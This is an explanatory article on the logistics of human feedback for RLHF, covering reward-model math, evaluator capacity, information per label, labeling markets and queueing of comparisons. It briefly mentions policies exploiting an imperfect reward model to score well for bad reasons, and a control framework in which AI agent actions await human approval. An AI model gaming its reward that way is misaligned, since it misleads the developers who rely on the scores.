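# Scaling human feedback collection for RLHF: evaluator capacity, queues and stratified sampling of prompts

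## How human preferences train a model, and how much evaluator time they take

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers pay evaluators, whom papers also call labelers, annotators, raters or contractors, to compare two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which response people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses an action (here, a response) for each situation (here, a prompt).

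The method exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with contractors comparing video clips one or two seconds long. Asking a person to reward every action directly would have taken too much human time. They estimated that the reward model cut human interaction by a factor of about 1,000. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, producing InstructGPT.

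A policy can generate responses far faster than people can read them, so human evaluation is still the slow part of RLHF. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes data collection as "a critical bottleneck" of the method.

### One label, from prompt to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. In it, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second.

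Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from text that customers had typed into OpenAI's public test interface, and had their contractors write the rest. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts. In the standard setup, the policy produces both responses to each prompt. It picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt yields different texts.

The evaluator reads both responses and chooses one. A label is one evaluator's recorded judgment on one comparison. Some interfaces offer a graded scale, from "much better" to "much worse", but developers usually reduce even an eight-point scale to a binary choice before training, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also points out that both responses may be wrong, since the chosen one only has to be better than the other. Christiano and colleagues asked for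 comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to be consistent that way.

To fit the reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

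$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that an evaluator picks Ramaphosa is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 would give 0.88, and a gap of 0 would give 0.5. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, and a single reward score has no meaning by itself.

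Training then adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices evaluators made. The loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice. In the example, it is about 0.31 if the evaluator picks Ramaphosa and about 1.31 if the evaluator picks Zuma. The unexpected choice also pushes the two scores harder, in a ratio of 0.73 to 0.27. Evaluators make careless mistakes even on easy pairs, and a few of these could distort the scores badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that an evaluator answers at random one time in ten, which keeps the predicted probability at or below 0.95 however far apart the scores are.

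The last step needs no evaluator. The policy answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is imperfect, and a policy that trains against it without restraint will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Leaving out an optional term for ordinary text prediction, Ouyang and colleagues maximized the average of

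$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the probability that the policy gives that response and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability that the starting model gives it. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. With $\beta$ at 0.1, say, a response that training has made twenty times as likely loses about 0.3 from its score. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached, which is where the saving in human time comes from.

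Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs. Evaluators do the same work with either method.

Training changes the policy, and its new responses may differ from the ones that evaluators judged. Researchers therefore use the term on-policy data for labels on responses from the current or a very recent version of the policy. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means that the data for each update must come from the latest version. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. By either standard, the South African pair is off-policy for anyone training a new model, since one answer came from Flan-T5-XXL and the other from GPT-4. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeatedly collecting comparisons on the current best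 policy, but most of their comparisons came from earlier models that had only learned to imitate human-written answers.

The term "on-policy" can mislead because it also describes the final training step alone. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, used on-policy reinforcement learning in which an existing public reward model scored the policy's own fresh responses, and it collected no new human labels.

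### How many comparisons a workforce can judge

Evaluator capacity is the amount of usable judgment that a workforce can supply in a given time. Measured in finished comparisons, it is

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{evaluators} \times \text{hours} \times \text{judgments per hour} \times \text{share not spent on check questions}}{\text{labels per comparison}}$$

A check question is a comparison with an agreed answer. The developer mixes check questions into the work to measure an evaluator's accuracy. Each one takes as long as any other comparison but adds nothing new to the training data. The number of labels per comparison rises above one when several people judge the same pair.

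For example, a team of forty evaluators who each work 25 hours a week and make 12 judgments an hour would make 12,000 judgments a week. If 10% of those go to check questions, 10,800 usable labels remain. At an average of 1.5 labels per comparison, the team finishes 7,200 comparisons a week. At one comparison per prompt, it would need between four and five weeks to cover as many prompts as Ouyang and colleagues had in their reward-model set.

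The 12 judgments an hour is the least certain number in that calculation, because speed depends heavily on what evaluators have to judge. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per pair of clips. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that 21 evaluators, who each judged 100 items per dataset, took a mean of 56 to 57 seconds to judge the helpfulness or harmlessness of a response. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators deliberately hard questions about a source document, with two long answers to each. A plain choice between the two answers took 419 seconds on average. The table applies these speeds to the illustrative team and keeps everything else the same.

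| Material | Time per judgment | Judgments per hour | Comparisons per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of 1–2 seconds (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 s | 720–1,200 | 432,000–720,000 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness items (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 56–57 s | about 63 | about 38,000 |
| Illustrative case | 300 s | 12 | 7,200 |
| Long answers about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 s | 8.6 | about 5,200 |

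The same forty people can thus finish seven times as many comparisons on short conversational material as on long documents. A paid hour will contain fewer judgments than either of the two recent timings implies, because *PERSONAJUDGE* leaves out idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, and CH-Wang and colleagues dropped outliers to limit the effect of breaks. The formula also doesn't account for work that the developer discards. Lambert expects more data to be lost to quality problems in the first batches of a new contract, while the developer and the vendor are still settling the instructions.

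Ouyang and colleagues got more out of each reading by having contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The pairs overlap heavily in what they reveal, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. A full ranking of nine responses can carry at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 separate yes/no answers could. When the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item fixed the overfitting.

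### How much information one label carries

Capacity counts all labels equally, even though labels from careful evaluators are much more informative than labels from careless ones. Information theory provides a way to measure this difference.

Suppose that one of two responses really is better, that each is equally likely to be the better one before anybody looks, and that an evaluator identifies it with probability $p$. Before the label arrives there is exactly one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy

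$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

so the label has supplied $1 - H(p)$ bits. Ozgur (2024), in *Lecture 19*, a set of Stanford course notes, derives the same expression for a communication line that flips each transmitted bit with a fixed probability. The step from wires to people is an old one in research on paid labeling. Lahouti and Hassibi (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing*, model every worker as a noisy channel whose input is a question and whose output is a possibly wrong answer.

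| Probability of a right answer, $p$ | Information per label | Labels needed per bit, at best | Matching Bradley-Terry score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | about 0.007 bits | 138 | 0.20 |
| 0.72 | about 0.14 bits | 7 | 0.94 |
| 0.85 | about 0.39 bits | 2.6 | 1.73 |

The information in a label falls much faster than the evaluator's accuracy. An evaluator who is right 85% of the time supplies 2.7 times as much information per label as one who is right 72% of the time, and 54 times as much as one who is right 55% of the time. The illustrative team's 10,800 usable labels a week, which take a thousand paid hours, supply at most about 4,200 bits at an accuracy of 0.85, 1,560 at 0.72 and 78 at 0.55. As the last column of the table shows, $p$ depends on the pair as well as the person. Under Bradley-Terry, the same evaluator is more often right when the two responses are further apart in quality.

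These weekly totals are upper limits, partly because repeated labels give overlapping information. At $p = 0.72$, the first label on a comparison supplies 0.14 bits, and a second, independent one adds about 0.12. $p$ is also hard to observe, and it differs from the rate at which evaluators agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among their contractors. Two people with independent errors would agree that often if each were right about 84% of the time.

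The assumption of a balanced question also matters, because labels on easy pairs are reliable but add little information. If the reward model already predicts the better response with a justified 95% confidence, a label from the 0.72 evaluator supplies only about 0.03 bits, a fifth of what it supplies on a balanced question.

A more basic objection is that some comparisons may have no "right" answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding any opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the question, especially where values are at stake. When the researchers filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The question about the South African president has a factual answer, but for many questions of tone or values, $p$ is an idealization,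 and $1 - H(p)$ is useful mainly for comparing ways of using evaluator time.

Ties are a smaller complication. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), on telling two models apart by human votes, leaves ties out as a best case, on the grounds that including them can only lower the effective information per judgment. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and considered them informative for the reward model as long as they were not too common.

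A choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information, however good the evaluator is. To get more from each comparison, CH-Wang and colleagues also asked evaluators to mark the passages they liked and disliked and to say why. This took 455 seconds per pair of responses instead of 419, an increase of 9%. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave a new pair to train on. One sitting could therefore produce about ten pairs, compared with one from a plain choice, though the researchers warn against simply counting pairs. In human judgments, the model trained on the rewrites reached an Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) of 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on plain choices. The test was small, with 277 annotated responses and one model of 8 billion parameters, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points. Even so,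 the method looks easy to try because it adds so little evaluator time.

Developers who run short of evaluator time have five main options. The simplest is to hire more evaluators or buy more of their hours. Better queue management gets each comparison to a suitable evaluator in time and avoids paying for labels that add little. Stratified sampling divides prompts into groups, for instance by task, language or difficulty, and draws a chosen number from each. Active selection sends evaluators the comparisons whose labels are expected to improve the reward model or the policy most. Developers can also have another model produce AI labels for most comparisons and keep their evaluators for the rest.

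## The case for buying more evaluator time

Hiring more evaluators makes sense if human judgment, rather than computing power, limits how well developers can train a policy. In a 2017 Atari experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the two cost about the same. Evaluators gave 5,000 labels at three to five seconds each, which took about five hours, or roughly $36 of work at the US minimum wage. Renting a computer for the day of training cost about $25.

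The comparison convinced them that there was little left to gain from using fewer labels. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total. Even a method that needed no labels would have left the $25 for computing, so using fewer labels could not cut the total by more than a factor of about 2.4. They limited the claim to "non-expert feedback". Their contractors worked from one or two sentences of instructions per task, since almost anyone can see which of two simulated robots is walking better.

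Language models have upset this balance. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a paper on dividing money between two kinds of training data, reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a chip that rented for $1.75. It cites an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 in human labor per example, which comes to $5,000 to $10,000 for the set, or about 3,000 to 6,000 times the cost of computing. This ratio overstates the case for hiring, because the training was among the cheapest kinds: supervised learning on school-level math problems, with most of the model's weights frozen. Reinforcement learning also requires computing to generate the policy's own responses, and large developers train far bigger models. Still, the ratio would have to fall more than a thousandfold to return to its 2017 level.

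The high cost of labels is as good a reason to spend less on them as to spend more. The case for buying more also assumes that additional labels still improve the model, which a later section examines.

### From a few seconds to two hours

Text slowed evaluators down because they had to read before they could compare. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an OpenAI project, evaluators needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. The researchers usually asked for three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time over all three and cut the average time per comparison from 4 minutes to about 2.3.

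*WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Comparing two answers took about ten minutes, and the work was hard enough that most of the 56 contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. One or two sentences of instructions were no longer enough, so OpenAI gave the contractors a video and a detailed document. Candidates also did a paid trial of a few hours, and researchers checked their work by hand.

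For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. The prompts covered a much wider range of tasks than summarization, and some touched on controversial subjects. The team therefore screened candidates with a test of how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups.

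The longest published evaluation times are for professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, with professionals from the same occupation as judges. The experts on the project had 14 years of experience on average. An expert took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's output, which cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. GPT-5 produced the output in about four and a half minutes for $0.76, so judging took 24 times as long as generating and cost over 100 times as much. GDPval measures finished models and doesn't collect training data, but a developer who wanted preference labels on such work would have to pay for the same kind of assessment.

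Ordinary text is much cheaper to judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated from Google Cloud's price list that a label on summaries of Reddit posts costs $0.67.

| Year | Material | Time per judgment | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Clips of games and robots (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 seconds | $0.007 |
| 2021 | Summaries of book passages (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*) | 2.3–4 minutes | not given |
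| 2021 | Answers based on web searches (*WebGPT*) | about 10 minutes | not given |
| 2023 | Summaries of Reddit posts (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | not given | $0.67 |
| 2025 | Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 minutes | $86 |

The table covers different jobs at different times, because researchers moved on to harder material as models mastered the easier kind. Some judgments are still short, such as those in *PERSONAJUDGE*, which took evaluators under a minute each in 2026. The argument also assumes that responses keep getting cheaper, which isn't always true. By GDPval's figures, GPT-5 cost about eleven times as much per task as the older GPT-4o, which cost roughly $0.07, but the increase hardly matters next to an $86 review.

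The extra money spent on experts doesn't buy more consistent labels either. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors. If two experts make independent errors, that rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 82%, and each label provides at most a third of a bit. One bit of information about professional work would therefore cost at least $260. Experts are still worth paying because other people can't judge the work at all, but a developer may want several of them on each comparison.

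Faster generation does not shorten the review. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that a worker who reviews every GPT-5 output can finish GDPval's tasks at most 3.6 times as fast as without the model. If GPT-5 answered instantly, the limit would rise only to about 3.7.

Better models reduce the time a careful reviewer needs, but slowly. In Lijo's model of checking, that time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a model that errs a tenth as often saves the reviewer about 11.5 minutes. This result assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and searches for one flaw at a time, which is simpler than comparing two long answers.

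### How developers buy labels

Developers often leave recruitment to a vendor. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The two sides first agree on instructions, which can be long and full of special cases. The early deliveries serve mainly for calibration, and the developer discards more of them than of the later ones. By week four or five, the developer hopes to see the labels improving its model.

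A team with the money for more evaluator time may still not get it, because vendors can't organize enough people to serve everybody and favor large accounts and famous names. Lambert compares access to good vendors with access to Nvidia's best chips, since both depend on personal connections. Developers have to book evaluators for coding and mathematics weeks ahead. A team that realizes it should collect its data a month later often can't move the date, because the vendor has already assigned those evaluators to other projects. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

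Developers also waste evaluator time. If the training pipeline isn't ready when the first batch arrives, the team can't tell the vendor what to change, and the labels become outdated. A team new to human data may spend the last weeks of a contract paying for comparisons between responses from a model it has no confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reach a final model, and treats this as a cost of doing business. He bases this on experience in a hurried market, not on a survey of contracts. But if he is right, doubling the budget can easily yield less than twice as many useful labels.

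### The expert market in 2025 and 2026

The amount AI developers now pay for expert time is strong evidence that they want it. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals and sells their work to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's New York Times report, which ran in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The company hired over 30,000 people in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also ran in Mint as *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A video editor could earn up to $45 an hour at Mercor, a poet $150 and a dermatologist $250. Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing also recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025).

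Mercor gives its average pay as $111 an hour, against $31 for AI trainers in general, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work. Rates vary a great deal even within one field. AITraining.jobs, the job board behind *The AI Training Rate Card*, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the rates offered to US residents ran from $24 at one platform to $300 at another.

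At these prices, Lambert's $500,000 would buy little expert judgment. Mercor's contractors receive $4 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year, which is a little under three quarters of the company's revenue of about $2 billion a year as of June 2026. On the same split, a $500,000 contract leaves about $365,000 for pay, which covers some 3,300 hours at $111 an hour. At GDPval's 109 minutes per judgment, that is about 1,800 judgments, or 300 a week. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an ordinary preference sample costs $1.30, so the same pay would cover about 280,000 of them.

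Developers have responded partly by changing what they ask experts to do. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (The Verge and New York Magazine, 2026). He reports a growing worry in the industry that training on ratings had made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Some workers write rubrics, others grade them, and others apply them to a chatbot's answers.

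A rubric takes hours to write, but it can be used to score any number of responses to the same prompt. If an expert spends three and a half hours writing one and the developer uses it to score 1,000 responses, the writing time comes to about 13 seconds per response, not far from the speeds of 2017. A person or a model must still apply the rubric to each response. For one test built from clinicians' conversations, Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes experts writing the rubrics and a model scoring the answers against them. A later section covers this form of AI labeling.

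The work also gets harder as models improve. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for problems that current models fail, and experts must first find them. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, constructs problems he believes no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that he then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and has the answer half an hour later.

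### Idle evaluators in a tight market

Many experts report having too little work, which we would not expect if expert time were simply scarce. Dzieza describes a copywriter, Katya, whose first project at Mercor stopped two days after she joined and never resumed. On her next project, managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone dropped what they were doing to claim some before they ran out. A screenwriter heard for five weeks that her project was about to restart.

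The news site Bianet reports that one project tripled its workforce while the client cut the time allowed per task. Victoria, a communications expert on the project, had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed three hours in total over her last two weeks. Nobody paid her for the time she spent refreshing the page. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time in the queue.

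People with complaints are probably more willing to talk to reporters, so these accounts can't show how common idleness is. But Mercor's own numbers also suggest that contractors have idle time. $4 million a day split among 30,000 contractors is about $133 each. At $111 an hour, that pays for 1.2 hours of work a day, or about eight hours a week. Many contractors have other jobs and may not want more work, but if the same people worked 25 hours a week, Mercor's supply of hours would triple.

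Yet Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, puts demand at three to four times what the company can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an interest in making demand look strong, but he and the idle workers could both be right, because an out-of-work screenwriter can't check a diagnosis. Demand also comes in bursts, since developers want whole batches by a deadline and may then pause or cancel the project. A vendor that must deliver on time has a reason to keep more people on call than it can keep busy, especially if it doesn't pay them for waiting. Victoria thought her project had been expanded for this reason, so that enough people would compete for tasks that none ever sat unclaimed.

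Requiring more tasks in the same hours can also make the labels worse. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, had to write requests that would defeat a model. When the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software, asked chatbots to help write the requests, and asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI. A second worker read his instructions with the timer off to look faster. Vendors' records from projects like these will understate how long careful work takes, and some of the "human" data will be partly machine-made.

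Good management takes time from the developer's own staff. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers paid evaluators to train on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons, they immediately told evaluators which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept measuring how often each evaluator agreed with them, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. On Victoria's project, team leaders rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changed guidelines.

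The evidence that selecting and training evaluators helps is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of contractors without giving them the screening test. These contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Screening may therefore add little for everyday prompts. But evaluators can agree and still be wrong, and the result probably wouldn't carry over to specialist subjects such as tax law.

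When training raises accuracy, it can be worth more than extra people. The illustrative team of forty supplies at most 4,200 bits a week if its members are right 85% of the time. Hiring forty untrained newcomers who are right 72% of the time would double the payroll but add only 1,560 bits a week, or 37%. Training the newcomers up to 85% would add another 2,640 bits a week for the same number of paid hours.

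Headcount is also a poor guide to capacity because a few evaluators can supply much of the data. In *WebGPT*, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of it, roughly ten times as much per person as the rest. OpenAI paid by the hour, so the five may have worked longer rather than faster. Either way, a developer with money to spend should first offer more hours to the people who already do the job well, and book them early.

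## Queuing comparisons and assigning them to evaluators

A developer can also try to get more useful labels from the evaluators it already has. The argument is that much of the evaluator time developers pay for produces no useful labels, because evaluators have to wait for work, comparisons go out of date before anyone judges them, and some comparisons go to people who can't judge them well.

*CLAMShell* (Haas, Wang and colleagues, 2015) measured this kind of delay across about 60,000 tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers labeled abstracts of medical papers. The median task took 4 minutes of work, but a new task waited a median of 36 minutes before anyone accepted it. Workers were free to do other things in the meantime, so the delay wasted no labor, but it held up whoever needed the labels. A developer that pays its own team by the hour, by contrast, pays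 for idle time whenever the queue is empty.

### The asynchronous pipeline of 2017

Christiano and colleagues, who produced the first detailed design for RLHF, ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy played a game or controlled a robot and learned from the reward model's scores. The second took pairs of clips from this behavior and sent them to contractors to compare. The third trained the reward model on the contractors' choices and passed the updated version back to the policy. No process waited for another, so training continued even when contractors took breaks and labels arrived more slowly.

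The team asked for labels at a falling rate. In the Atari experiments, contractors first compared 500 pairs of clips from a policy that had learned nothing yet. After that, the rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames of training so far. At 5 million frames, contractors were supposed to label half as fast as at the start, and at 45 million a tenth as fast. Early labels were valuable because a policy that trains on a poor reward model may never recover. The team still needed some late labels, because the policy kept reaching situations that no contractor had seen.

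The contractors kept to this schedule only roughly. They booked time slots in a spreadsheet, and for Atari they could start up to half an hour early or late. Their instructions told them to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran "out of clips", so evaluators could sit idle even in this small project.

Uneven speeds also affected what the reward model learned. A contractor who judges several hundred pairs in one burst sees the policy at a single stage of its training, so the labels are concentrated in a narrow part of the data. On many of the Atari games, a program that knew the true score gave about the same results as the contractors with 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues listed uneven labeling as one possible reason, along with contractors' mistakes and disagreements. They didn't separate the effects of the three, so timing may account for only a small part of the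 gap. They were more confident that one simulated robot progressed irregularly because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule.

### How waiting grows with load

Queueing theory, which grew out of work on telephone exchanges, gives a way to calculate such delays. Suppose that $\lambda$ comparisons arrive per hour and that each of $c$ evaluators can judge $\mu$ per hour. The load is the share of the team's time that the work takes up:

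$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{c\mu}$$

Little's law connects the length of the queue to the wait. If $L$ is the average number of comparisons waiting and $W$ the average time each one waits, then

$$L = \lambda W$$

The law holds for almost any queue that isn't growing without limit, in whatever order people take the comparisons.

To calculate $W$ itself, we need assumptions about randomness. The standard model, known as M/M/c, has one shared queue. Comparisons arrive at random moments, and judging times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. The average wait is then

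$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

$P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that every evaluator is busy when a comparison arrives. With $a = \lambda/\mu$, a formula by the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang gives it as

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}$$

Take ten evaluators who each judge 12 comparisons an hour, or 120 between them.

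| Arrivals per hour | Load | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Comparisons waiting | Evaluators idle, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.80 | 41% | 1.0 min | 1.6 | 2 |
| 108 | 0.90 | 67% | 3.3 min | 6 | 1 |
| 117 | 0.975 | 91% | 18 min | 36 | 0.25 |
| 119 | 0.992 | 97% | 58 min | 115 | 0.08 |

Going from 108 to 117 arrivals adds 8% to the work but makes the wait more than five times as long. This happens because the team can't use idle time at ten o'clock to handle a rush at eleven, and a team with almost no slack takes very long to work off a backlog. At 120 arrivals or more, the average wait grows without limit.

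Variation in judging time makes the wait longer still. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study offices where people check drafts written by AI. They treat the team as a single server, for which the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+v}{2} \cdot m$$

Here $m$ is the average time per job, and $v$ is the variance of that time divided by $m^2$. If every comparison takes exactly five minutes, $v$ is 0. If half take one minute and half take nine, the average is still five, but $v$ is 0.64 and the wait is 64% longer. Judging times for real preference data vary at least this much. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained public reward models, judging one pair took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes.

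### Why a developer can avoid most of the idle time

A developer can decide when to generate each comparison, unlike a call center, which can't control when calls arrive. The developer can keep a small stock ready and add a new comparison whenever an evaluator finishes one, so that evaluators always have work and the queue doesn't grow. Little's law relates the size of the stock to how long each comparison waits. The ten evaluators finish 120 comparisons an hour, so each comparison waits 15 minutes with 30 in stock and an eight-hour day with 960.

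A long wait matters in RLHF because a comparison goes stale if the policy keeps training in the meantime. A developer can avoid this within a batch by holding the policy fixed while gathering it, a tradeoff discussed in a later section. Delay is a more serious problem in *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, where risky actions wait for human approval and a review is useless once the action can no longer be undone. If no reviewer can get to an action in time, the system must refuse it. In RLHF, the developer can just delete the old comparison and generate another, which costs very little compared with an evaluator's time.

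So poor queuing should not cause a competent developer's evaluators much idle time while a project is running. At a load of 0.9, perfect queuing would raise output by at most 11%. The idleness that contractors described to reporters came largely from gaps between tasks and projects, which a better queue wouldn't close. A falling label rate like the one from 2017 also creates a staffing problem. If ten evaluators are just enough at the start, five will have nothing to do once the rate has halved, unless the developer moves them to another project.

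A team's output also depends on more than judging speed. Fewer than 20 people labeled data for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week in total. Even at five minutes a pair, 3,000 labels would take 250 hours, or about 13 hours per person for a team of 19. Some of the labelers were authors who volunteered their time, so they may have spent the rest of the week on other work.

### Deciding who judges what

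The simplest rule is first come, first served, which works far better with one shared queue than with separate ones. If each of the ten evaluators had a separate queue with a tenth of the 108 arrivals, the average wait would be 45 minutes instead of 3.3, because one person's queue can grow while a colleague has nothing to do. For RLHF, however, the rule means that evaluators always get the oldest comparison, the one closest to going stale. If freshness matters, it makes more sense to serve the newest first and delete any that pass a set age.

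Priority rules let evaluators take some comparisons ahead of others that arrived earlier. Suppose a fifth of the 117 comparisons arriving each hour are urgent, perhaps because they come from the newest version of the policy. If evaluators always take these first, an urgent comparison waits 34 seconds on average and an ordinary one about 23 minutes. The overall average is still 18 minutes, because priority only redistributes the waiting time. If the developer then deletes comparisons that have waited too long, ordinary prompts will slowly disappear from the data.

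Routing comparisons by skill or language improves the labels, but comparisons wait longer than they would in a shared queue. If we split the ten evaluators into two groups of five, each with half of the 108 arrivals, the average wait rises from 3.3 to 7.6 minutes. Suppose the groups are lawyers and programmers who are right 85% of the time in their own field and 60% in the other. Sending each comparison to the right group instead of to whoever is free raises the average information per label from 0.21 to 0.39 bits. The accuracies are invented, but they show why a better-qualified evaluator is usually worth a few extra minutes of waiting.

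Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used four pools of evaluators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. They sent science and mathematics questions to people with a relevant degree, code to people with work experience in software, prompts in languages other than English to fluent speakers, and the rest to a general pool. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part.

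Some specialties have very few comparisons. Indonesian, one of 13 natural languages in the data besides English, accounts for about 170. A separate queue for so few can leave its evaluators idle most of the time, so it is better to collect such comparisons and release them together.

Routing can also make it hard to tell differences between prompts from differences between evaluators. Of two vendors, Scale AI handled the general, science and code comparisons, and Translated handled the multilingual ones. Scale AI's evaluators often called one response clearly better, while Translated's more often saw only a slight difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors may have trained their evaluators differently, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. Sending some of the same comparisons to both vendors would help settle the question.

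### Check questions and limits on one person's share

To route comparisons by skill, a developer must know how accurate each evaluator is, and check questions measure this slowly. In the illustrative team of forty, each person makes 300 judgments a week, of which 30 are check questions. For someone who is right 85% of the time, a week of checks gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish 85% from 72%. After four weeks, the margin is still more than 6 points.

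A check question also needs an agreed answer, which preference comparisons may lack. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator who judges some comparisons carefully and answers the others at random. Suppose 72% of careful people prefer response A. Two careful people will then agree only 60% of the time, while someone who answers everything at random will agree with either of them 50% of the time. A developer would need nearly 300 such questions to tell a careful evaluator from a random one with a 5% risk of error each way.

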